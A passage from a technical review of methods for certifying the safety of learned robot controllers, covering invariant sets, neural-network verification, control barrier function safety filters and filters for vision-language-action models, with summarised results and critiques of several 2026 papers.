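dy1/dt = −y1 and dy2/dt = −2y2

Each new coordinate shrinks towards zero independently of the other, so every box around zero in these coordinates is invariant. The box becomes a slanted parallelogram when plotted as position against velocity.

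Song and colleagues train a second neural network to find curved coordinates of this kind. The network is invertible, so each state corresponds to exactly one point in the new coordinates. They fix a cube in these coordinates and train the second network until simulated runs that start in the cube stay inside it, concentrating on the starting points whose runs go farthest outside. These runs last only three steps and cover only sampled states, so they don't prove that the cube is invariant. A verifier called α,β-CROWN then checks whether every state in the cube stays in the cube at the next step. If the check succeeds, the cube is invariant, and so is the corresponding curved set in the original coordinates.

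Song and colleagues' search found a set for all 45 controllers they tested: 20 for a pendulum (two state coordinates), 20 for a pole balanced on a cart (four), and 5 for an aircraft moving in a vertical plane (six). An earlier method, adapted for comparison, found no set for any of them. The comparison is weak, however, because that method normally adjusts the controller and the certificate together, and Song and colleagues had to keep the controller fixed.

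The size of the sets varied greatly. Domain experts had specified a preferred box of starting states for each system, and the following table compares the volumes:

| System | State coordinates | Volume of the set, relative to the preferred box |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 52–73% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 4–150% |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 0.016–0.025% |

For the aircraft, a starting state drawn at random from the preferred box has at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of falling in the certified set. The certified sets typically extend further than the preferred box along three of the six coordinates, and over half as far along two more. But they are so thin and slanted that each fills well under 1% of the box that just encloses it.

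An invariant set is safe only if it contains no harmful states. The search doesn't enforce this, so the engineer must check it separately. For the pole on a cart, every set extended beyond the preferred range for both the cart's position and the pole's angle. If those ranges had been safety limits, the sets would have been invariant but unsafe.

### Proofs over a limited number of steps

Some tasks need a guarantee only for a fixed time, such as ten seconds of docking. For these, a verifier can bound the states reachable in one step from a set of initial states, then repeat the calculation from each new bound until the end of the task. If none of the bounds includes a harmful state, the run is safe from every initial state.

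Errors in the bounds can accumulate, much as action errors do. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square region by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier replaces the square with that box at every step, the bound after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the real region.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this growth by treating the whole run as one calculation. Its program, CLIPPER, encloses the nonlinear dynamics between flat surfaces so that it can carry the same linear bounds through both the robot and the network at every step. When a bound is too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of either a network unit or a state coordinate, including at steps in the middle of the run. In two tests, splitting both at the start and in the middle gave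 final bounds 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start, with the same number of pieces.

The 12 standard problems used to test CLIPPER have between 2 and 12 state coordinates and between 10 and 50 steps. The required property is false in four of them. CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight, and CORA, the strongest competing program, proved it in five. CLIPPER took half a second on a cruise-control problem with six coordinates and 50 steps, but more than 14 minutes on a navigation problem with four coordinates and 30 steps. It failed on a spacecraft docking problem with four coordinates and on a quadrotor problem with twelve. The number of coordinates alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is.

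A safety proof that covers only T steps extends to all time if every state reachable after T steps lies back inside the initial set. The same proof applies again from there, so the states visited during those T steps form an invariant set. This can work even if the initial set is not invariant by itself, for example when a robot swings out of it and is back inside by step T.

### How certified regions shrink

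In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, then use branch and bound to verify that the function decreases everywhere in the certified set except close to the target. This condition is stronger than invariance, which requires a check only at the boundary. They report how long the proofs take and how much of a chosen region the proofs cover.

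Their bounds use the network's curvature as well as its slope. If the verifier must determine a value to within δ in n dimensions, using slope alone can require a number of pieces proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ. Using curvature too reduces the exponent to n/2, although the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.01 in eight dimensions requires 10⁸ pieces instead of 10¹⁶.

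The certified share of the region fell quickly. For comparison, one of the last two columns of this table gives the width, relative to the region, of a smaller copy of the region with the same volume as the certified set. The other gives the share of the region that the largest possible ellipsoid would fill.

| System | State coordinates | Certified share | Equivalent width | Largest ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
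| Pendulum | 2 | 72–75% | 85–87% | 79% |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 62–64% | 79–80% | 79% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 40–42% | 74–75% | 52% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 5.4% | 48% | 31% |

Part of the fall is geometric, because a rounded set fills less of a box as the dimension grows. An ellipsoid would cover at most 8% of the box in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. But the set for the pole on a cart is much smaller than geometry alone would explain. The systems also differ in their dynamics and actuator strength, so the table does not isolate the effect of dimension.

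The main check took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum, 13 seconds for the pole on a cart, about 8 minutes for a quadrotor with six coordinates, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method may become impractical in high dimensions.

These results are consistent with Harapanahalli and Coogan's proof for a line of vehicles with 56 coordinates. Their method avoids splitting the region into pieces, so its running time grows slowly, but they choose a region close to the target in advance and train the network to keep it invariant. Their result shows that a proof can be fast in 56 dimensions, but not that a controller copied from demonstrations would have a certifiable region large enough for its task.

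### What the proof assumes

Each of these proofs applies to a mathematical model of the robot. In Yin and colleagues' pendulum model, the force of gravity tipping the pendulum over is proportional to its angle, even at angles as large as 2.5 radians (143 degrees). On a real pendulum, that force is proportional to the sine of the angle, which is only 0.6 at 2.5 radians, so a certificate for the linear model doesn't by itself cover the real pendulum.

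An imperfect model can still support a proof if the engineer has a reliable limit on its error. Wei and colleagues treat the difference between the model and the robot as a disturbance, and require the Lyapunov function to decrease for every disturbance within the limit. If the limit holds only with 99% confidence, the guarantee also holds only with 99% confidence. The limit must also be large enough to cover the disturbances the robot will meet. Their quadrotor proof allows for wind that accelerates the vehicle by up to 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03% of gravity, so even a light gust could exceed it.

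A digital controller holds each action fixed until its next update. A proof in discrete time checks the state only at these updates, so it can miss a harmful state between them. A car moving at 10 metres per second with an update every 0.1 seconds travels a metre between checks, and it could hit a thin post even though both checked states are harmless. Song and colleagues bound how far the state can move between updates and require the invariant set, widened by that distance, to avoid every harmful state. They add that engineers can ignore the widening in practice if the updates are frequent enough, but a strict proof has to include it.

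The discrete model must also predict the state correctly at each update. Akinwande and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For the warehouse cart, Euler's rule is p_next = p + 0.1v, which omits the term 0.005u. If the cart accelerates towards the wall at 1 metre per second squared for 50 steps, Euler's method places it 25 centimetres further from the wall than it is. Using Euler's method follows the benchmark's guidelines, but a proof about a real cart would have to account for the difference.

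These methods also assume that the network receives the exact state. If the network uses a camera instead, the verifier needs a model of every image the camera could produce in each state, or at least a proven bound on the error in the position estimated from the image.

### When the proof fails

A verifier can fail to prove invariance for three different reasons, all of which occur in the interval example.

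A proof of invariance can fail because the set is wrong. Suppose the network's output is 0.05 above −0.7x at x = 0.05. The next state is then 0.075, so the interval [−0.05, 0.05] is not invariant. The larger intervals [−0.1, 0.1] and [−1, 1] are invariant, so the engineer can keep the controller and change the set. A box of positions and velocities must also be replaced if no controller can keep the state inside it.

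The bound may be too loose. For example, using separate ranges gave [−1.95, 1.95] for a network that keeps the state within 0.55 of zero. In such cases, more splitting or a better verifier can make the proof possible without changing the set or the network.

A proof may also fail because the controller is unsafe. If the network always outputs zero, for example, x grows by 20% at each step, so no interval around zero is invariant, and a better verifier would only confirm this.

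The verifier α,β-CROWN returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the check was inconclusive, which does not imply that the system is unsafe (Akinwande et al.). "False" means that at least one state in the proposed set has its next state outside it. The set is therefore not invariant, but the robot may return to it a moment later without having come near anything harmful. The engineer should simulate the run from such a state to see what happens. If the robot collides with something, the controller is unsafe from that state. If the robot returns to the set, a larger set may be invariant.

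A cloned network may have no useful invariant set. For example, the car that copies its expert's late braking with 95% of the force stays safe forever only if it is already at rest. Choosing a different set or verifier doesn't help, because neither changes the network's actions. To rely on the network alone, the engineer has to retrain it, either on new expert actions at the states where the proof failed or with an invariance condition in the training loss.

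## Correcting the learned controller with a safety filter

If the invariance proof fails for the network alone, an engineer can add a safety filter instead of retraining the network. While the robot runs, the filter checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that would violate the barrier condition. The engineer then has to prove invariance only for the network and filter together.

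### The filter as an optimisation

At every control step, the filter solves a small problem:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over the permitted actions u,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side of the constraint is dh/dt, so the constraint is the barrier condition. If the network's action π(x) satisfies it, the filter passes that action on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs the nearest action that satisfies the constraint.

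The constraint is linear in u. If the limits on the actions are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of about 1,000 solutions per second.

For the car, with h = d − v²/12 and α(h) = h, the constraint is u ≥ 6(1 − h/v), as before. The action is a single number, so the filter outputs the larger of the network's braking and this minimum. At 10 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall, h is 1.67 and the minimum is 5, so the filter raises a network output of 0 or 3 to 5 and leaves an output of 5.5 unchanged.

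The filter also corrects the network that brakes as late as its expert but with only 95% of the force. At 10 metres per second, the car now starts to slow 18.33 metres from the wall instead of 8.33. From then on, h shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the car never gets to the point where the network would brake too weakly.

Cosner and colleagues state the theorem behind this. If h is a control barrier function, any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the barrier condition keeps C forward invariant, regardless of how the engineer obtained the controller. Behind the filter, a smooth network with random weights would keep the car in C as reliably as a well-trained one, though the car might never reach the loading bay. The proof therefore requires no coverage radius or bound on the cloning error, but it does require h, the dynamics, the current state and, at every state in C,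 a permitted action that satisfies the constraint.

### When no permitted action is enough

At 10 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, h is −3.33, and the constraint requires braking of 8. The brakes can deliver only 6, so the optimisation has no solution. The car was already outside C and would crash even under full braking, so the failure to find a solution is not a malfunction of the filter.

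A badly chosen set can also leave the filter with no acceptable action. An engineer might choose h = d, which describes the constraint set S, because a distance sensor measures d directly. Then dh/dt = −v, so the action doesn't appear in the constraint. With α(h) = h, the filter accepts every action while v is at most d, and none once v exceeds d. A car coasting at 20 metres per second gets no correction until it is 20 metres from the wall, although it needs 33.3 metres to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 12.6 metres per second.

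Castañeda and colleagues name two main difficulties in designing a filter. The engineer needs a control invariant set, which generally differs from the set that distance measurements give, and must also find a function h that satisfies the barrier condition on that control invariant set.

The set must also be control invariant under the limits of the real actuators. Suppose the filter is designed for braking of up to 6 metres per second squared, but on a wet road the brakes deliver at most 3. As before, a car coasting at 10 metres per second gets its first correction 18.33 metres from the wall. It could still stop within 16.67 metres, but the filter commands only gentle braking at first. By the time the filter commands more than 3, the car is moving at 8.5 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop, with only 10.2 left. It hits the wall at about 3 metres per second. Because the filter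 was designed for braking of 6, its optimisation still had a solution until the car was less than 2 metres from the wall, when it was too late to stop.

### Computing the set when part of the model is a network

For the car, a formula for h follows from the physics of braking. For many robots, engineers don't have an accurate physical model, so they train a network to predict what a simple model gets wrong:

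x_next = f_0(x, u) + f_NN(x, u)

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, give a way to approximate the largest control invariant set for such a model. Their algorithm works by elimination:

1. Cover the constraint set with boxes.
2. For each box, look for one action that takes every state in the box to a state inside the remaining boxes.
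3. If there is no such action, split the box and try again, or discard it if it is already very small.
4. Repeat until a full pass removes nothing.

Every state in the surviving boxes has an action that leads back into them, so together they form a control invariant set.

Ye and colleagues carry out the second step by testing finitely many actions, even though infinitely many are available. They enclose the next state in a box whose edges move linearly with the action. Whether that box fits inside the surviving boxes can change only at actions where one of its edges lines up with an edge of a surviving box. These actions divide the set of all actions into finitely many regions, and testing one action from each is enough.

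A second algorithm finds boxes from which failure is certain. It marks a box as lost if every action leads out of the constraint set or into boxes it has already marked. The boundary of the largest control invariant set lies in the boxes that neither algorithm has classified, and the total volume of these boxes shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

In one test, a car moving at 6 metres per second had to stay within 0.75 metres of the middle of its lane. A network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units entirely replaced the physical model. At the finest resolution, 1,024 intervals per coordinate, the computation took 3.8 seconds when the car could steer by up to 5 degrees and 0.9 seconds when it could steer by up to 10. In another test, a vehicle drifted in a turbulent current, which a network with three layers of 256 units had learned to model. The computation took 80 seconds at 1,024 intervals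 per coordinate and 34 minutes at 4,096. Both systems had only two state coordinates. With six, a uniform grid of 1,024 intervals per coordinate would have about 10^18 boxes.

The resulting set is control invariant for the learned model, which may differ from the robot. In the lane-keeping test, the network's mean squared error on held-out samples was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If that figure is in square metres, the typical error is 0.7 millimetres, about half the width of the smallest box. A prediction just inside the set could then correspond to a real state just outside it. The figure is also only an average over samples, whereas a proof about the robot would need an error bound that holds for every state and action in the set. The engineer then faces the coverage problem again, this time for the model's training data. Ye and colleagues leave uncertainty in the model to future work.

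### Learning h from safe demonstrations and images

Castañeda and colleagues tried to build a filter from recorded images and actions, with no model and no examples of failure. They assumed that none of the demonstrations contains a state from which failure is inevitable. One network compresses each image into a few numbers, which serve as the state. A second learns the dynamics of those numbers in the form f(x) + g(x)u, so that the filter remains a quadratic program, and a third learns the barrier function h.

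Training h requires examples of states to avoid. A cloned network first estimates how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in a given state. The method then draws random actions, keeps the unlikely ones and uses the learned dynamics to predict the state each one leads to one step later. It labels these states unsafe. Training pushes h above zero at the demonstrated states and below zero at the predicted ones, and penalises any recorded action that breaks the barrier condition.

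These labels reflect what is unusual, which may not be dangerous. If every driver in the recordings braked at 3 metres per second squared, braking at 6 would be unlikely, and the method would label the resulting slower state as unsafe. A filter trained on these labels could resist the emergency braking that would prevent a crash.

The filter still worked well in two simulations, where it corrected controllers that ignored safety. One controller headed straight for its goal, and the other drove straight ahead down a corridor with corners. Without a filter, the first robot spent 46.7% of its time in collision or outside the room, and the second spent 81% touching a wall. The filter cut these figures to 0.28% and 1.56%. A simpler filter that only ruled out unlikely actions cut them to 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting, and it changed the controllers' actions far more. Unlike h, the likelihood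 of a single action does not indicate whether the robot can stay among familiar states later.

The remaining 1.56% is about 0.8 seconds of contact in each 50-second run. Castañeda and colleagues state that they have no guarantee that any set is invariant, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite number of points. A proof would require those conditions to hold at every point, with dense data or bounds on the networks to cover the gaps between training points. It would also require a bound on the error of the learned dynamics.

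### Staying where the camera recognises the goal

The recovery controller of Ahmed and colleagues keeps a robot arm where its camera can see the goal and the cloned network can recognise it. The aim is what they call an "execution guarantee": from inside that region, the network reaches its own maximum success rate. To find that region, they shift and rotate the camera poses from the demonstrations and render the image the camera would see from each new pose. They then give each pose two scores. A visibility score falls from 1 towards 0 as the goal moves away from the centre of the image, and is 0 once the goal leaves the image. A recognition score compares the network's internal features for the rendered image with its features for the demonstration images:

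recognition = exp(−D²/2)

where D measures how far the new features lie from the demonstrated ones. Ahmed and colleagues multiply the two scores to get h and define the region as all states with h ≥ 0. They also limit the gripper's height, tilt and distance from the goal.

The formula for h multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, so h is never negative and the condition h ≥ 0 excludes nothing. Elsewhere in the paper, states that fail either test get negative values, which suggests that the program subtracts a threshold missing from the formula. Without a threshold, h is zero wherever the goal is out of view, so its gradient there is also zero, but the paper's form of Nagumo's theorem requires a nonzero gradient at the boundary.

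The filter's constraint also has the wrong sign. For an arm that can move in any direction with velocity u, the barrier condition is ∇h · u ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number, but Ahmed and colleagues print ∇h · u ≤ αh. Suppose the arm moves along a line, the region ends at x = 1, and h = 1 − x, so that ∇h = −1. With α = 1, the correct condition is u ≤ 1 − x, which slows the arm as it approaches the edge and stops it there. The printed condition is u ≥ x − 1, which at the edge allows any outward speed and prevents the arm from moving back in. It also contradicts the boundary condition they give earlier, ∇h · dx/dt > 0. The recovery controller improved results considerably, so the error is probably in the text and not in the program.

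The improvement was largest where the network alone did badly. Ahmed and colleagues tested two cloned networks among distracting objects, with these success rates:

| Setting | Network | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Crossway Diffusion Policy | 48–52% | 78–80% |
| Simulation | Diffusion Policy | 75–80% | 92–93% |
| Real arm | Crossway Diffusion Policy | 50–60% | 82–84% |
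| Real arm | Diffusion Policy | 65–70% | 86% |

The real arm succeeded in 42–51% of runs without recovery and 80–84% with it in tests that combined new starting positions, pushes during the run and unfamiliar objects.

Ahmed and colleagues promise only the network's own maximum success rate, which they take from trials. This is weaker than a guarantee in the usual sense, because one run in five still fails. The success rates with recovery are also higher than the rates in those trials, so the trials had not measured a maximum.

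Even if h and the sign were corrected and the arm could move immediately in any direction, Nagumo's theorem would prove only that the arm can stay where the camera recognises the goal, not that it will pick anything up. Ahmed and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that a network that recognises the goal will reach it. The region also doesn't exclude collisions, except with the table. The experiments are good evidence that the recovery controller helps, but they don't justify the word "guarantee".

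### Filters for general-purpose robot networks

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as OpenVLA, are networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot commands. A filter is attractive for them because it doesn't change the model. But the filter needs a set that matches the objects currently on the table, so it must build h while the robot runs.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, do this with depth cameras. A computer marks which parts of the workspace are occupied, then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

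∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = a chosen negative value, with h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

The solution is positive everywhere in the free space and falls smoothly to zero at the obstacles, like the temperature in a heated room with ice-cold walls.

To protect the whole arm, the filter imposes the barrier condition at sample points on the arm's surface. Every point on the surface lies within ε of a sample, and the filter enlarges the obstacles by ε to account for the gaps between samples. The samples only need to cover a two-dimensional surface, so their number doesn't grow exponentially with the number of joints. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds sample points around it.

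Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. With the filter, the VLA model π0.5 avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, up from 23.1% without it, and completed more tasks. The proof assumes that the cameras never underestimate an obstacle and that the arm closely follows the commanded joint speeds. It also assumes unlimited joint speeds, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that approaches faster than the arm can retreat. At least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed in the 8.8% of runs that ended in a collision.

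The filter also has to know which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that one small component of π0.5, an attention head, concentrates on the part of the image that contains the object the arm is moving towards. Their filter reads this signal at each step and treats every other object as an obstacle. They compared it with a filter that gets one obstacle's exact position at the start of the run and never updates it. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the results were:

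| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Task done without collision, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| Positions updated at every step | 27% | 27% | 56% |

A barrier function based on an obstacle's old position gives almost no protection once the obstacle has moved. Updating the positions mostly fixes this, but more than a quarter of the runs still ended in a collision. The filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things, and the cameras sometimes misjudge an object's shape. Park and colleagues also simplified the condition that separates the gripper from an obstacle, and they describe their barrier function h as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

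When the optimisation has no solution, the arm stops. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a slow arm among still objects, because states at rest form a control invariant set. It would not help a car at 10 metres per second, which can't stop at once, or an arm in the path of a moving object.

### Safe but unable to finish the task

Each correction moves the robot away from where the network would have taken it, and the network may have no training data for the new state. The filter's proof guarantees that the robot will avoid collisions there, but not that it will complete the task, so the robot may stay safe without making progress.

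Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm. It had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct path. They fine-tuned two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary training set, the demonstrator always took the direct path. For the other two sets, 150 of the 200 demonstrations were different. In one, the demonstrator followed curved or sideways paths with nothing in the way. In the other, the demonstrator went over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision:

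| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, though it often finished the task anyway. With the filter, none of the 240 runs in the table ended in a collision, but π0.5 trained on direct paths almost never finished. Making the demonstrations more varied, without adding more, largely fixed this. The varied paths could be demonstrated without knowing where obstacles would be, and they worked nearly as well as the detours.

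The variety can come from another task. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 direct demonstrations of closing the drawer and 100 detour demonstrations from the sponge task, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations were direct.

Even after training on the same demonstrations, π0.5 needed the filter to avoid collisions in every run. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter, the rate was 100% in all four cases.

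Huang and colleagues also give a short proof that if the new demonstrations resemble the states the robot visits under the filter more closely than the old ones do, adding them to the old ones brings the training data closer to those states. The result is correct, but it doesn't bound the success rate, and an engineer can't check its premise before running the robot. The proof also assumes that the visited states stay fixed, whereas retraining the network changes them.

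More training data doesn't help if the filter itself holds the robot in place. For example, a network might always steer a robot that can move in any direction straight towards a goal behind a wide, flat wall. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into it, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole velocity points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stays stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the side effects of filters, along with endless loops and paths that run off to infinity. For linear systems, the paper's method adjusts the controller and the filter together, which removed some of these resting points in simulation while keeping the safe set invariant.

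### Rules given in words

Some rules have no obvious formula for h. A user may want a robot to avoid the wine bottle today and the milk tomorrow. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter that takes the rule as a sentence, in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. A network called a critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too low, the filter generates alternative actions and, from those the critic rates as safe, picks the one closest to the proposed action.

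They tested it with simple controllers that ignored the rule. One version of the filter received exact object positions from the simulator, and the other used camera images:

| Task | Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
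| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Blocks picked up in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |

The filter did best at stacking, where the rule specifies which block to pick up next. In the wiping task, it prevented few collisions and almost stopped the robot from working. Separate filters trained for each object cut wiping collisions to 18% when given exact positions, so using one network for every rule made the filter less effective at wiping.

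The filter partly distinguished the object named in a rule from other objects. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the robot towards an object in the block-moving scene, it touched the object in 26% of runs if the rule named that object and in 74% if it didn't. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made little difference. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the rule.

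Training the critic requires labels showing which states break the rule. Tabbara and colleagues calculated these from object positions, but no such calculation exists for a rule like "don't leave the cup unstable", so they tested eleven vision-language models on images of 250 violations and 250 harmless states. The most accurate model overall detected 56% of the violations, and four models detected fewer than 2%. The test was hard because disturbing any object counted as a violation and the models were shown only a single moment. Still, a critic trained on such labels would learn to treat many violations as harmless.

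Engineers can still bound a learned filter's errors probabilistically, and *CrossSafe* (2026) lists several works that do this with conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer makes 99 test runs, records how far the critic overestimated the safety margin in each, and takes the 95th smallest overestimate as a reserve. If the next run comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that its overestimate is no larger than the reserve. The filter can then reject any action whose estimated margin is below the reserve. But a stricter filter changes which states the robot visits, so the engineer has to repeat the test runs with the new setting before relying on the 95% figure.
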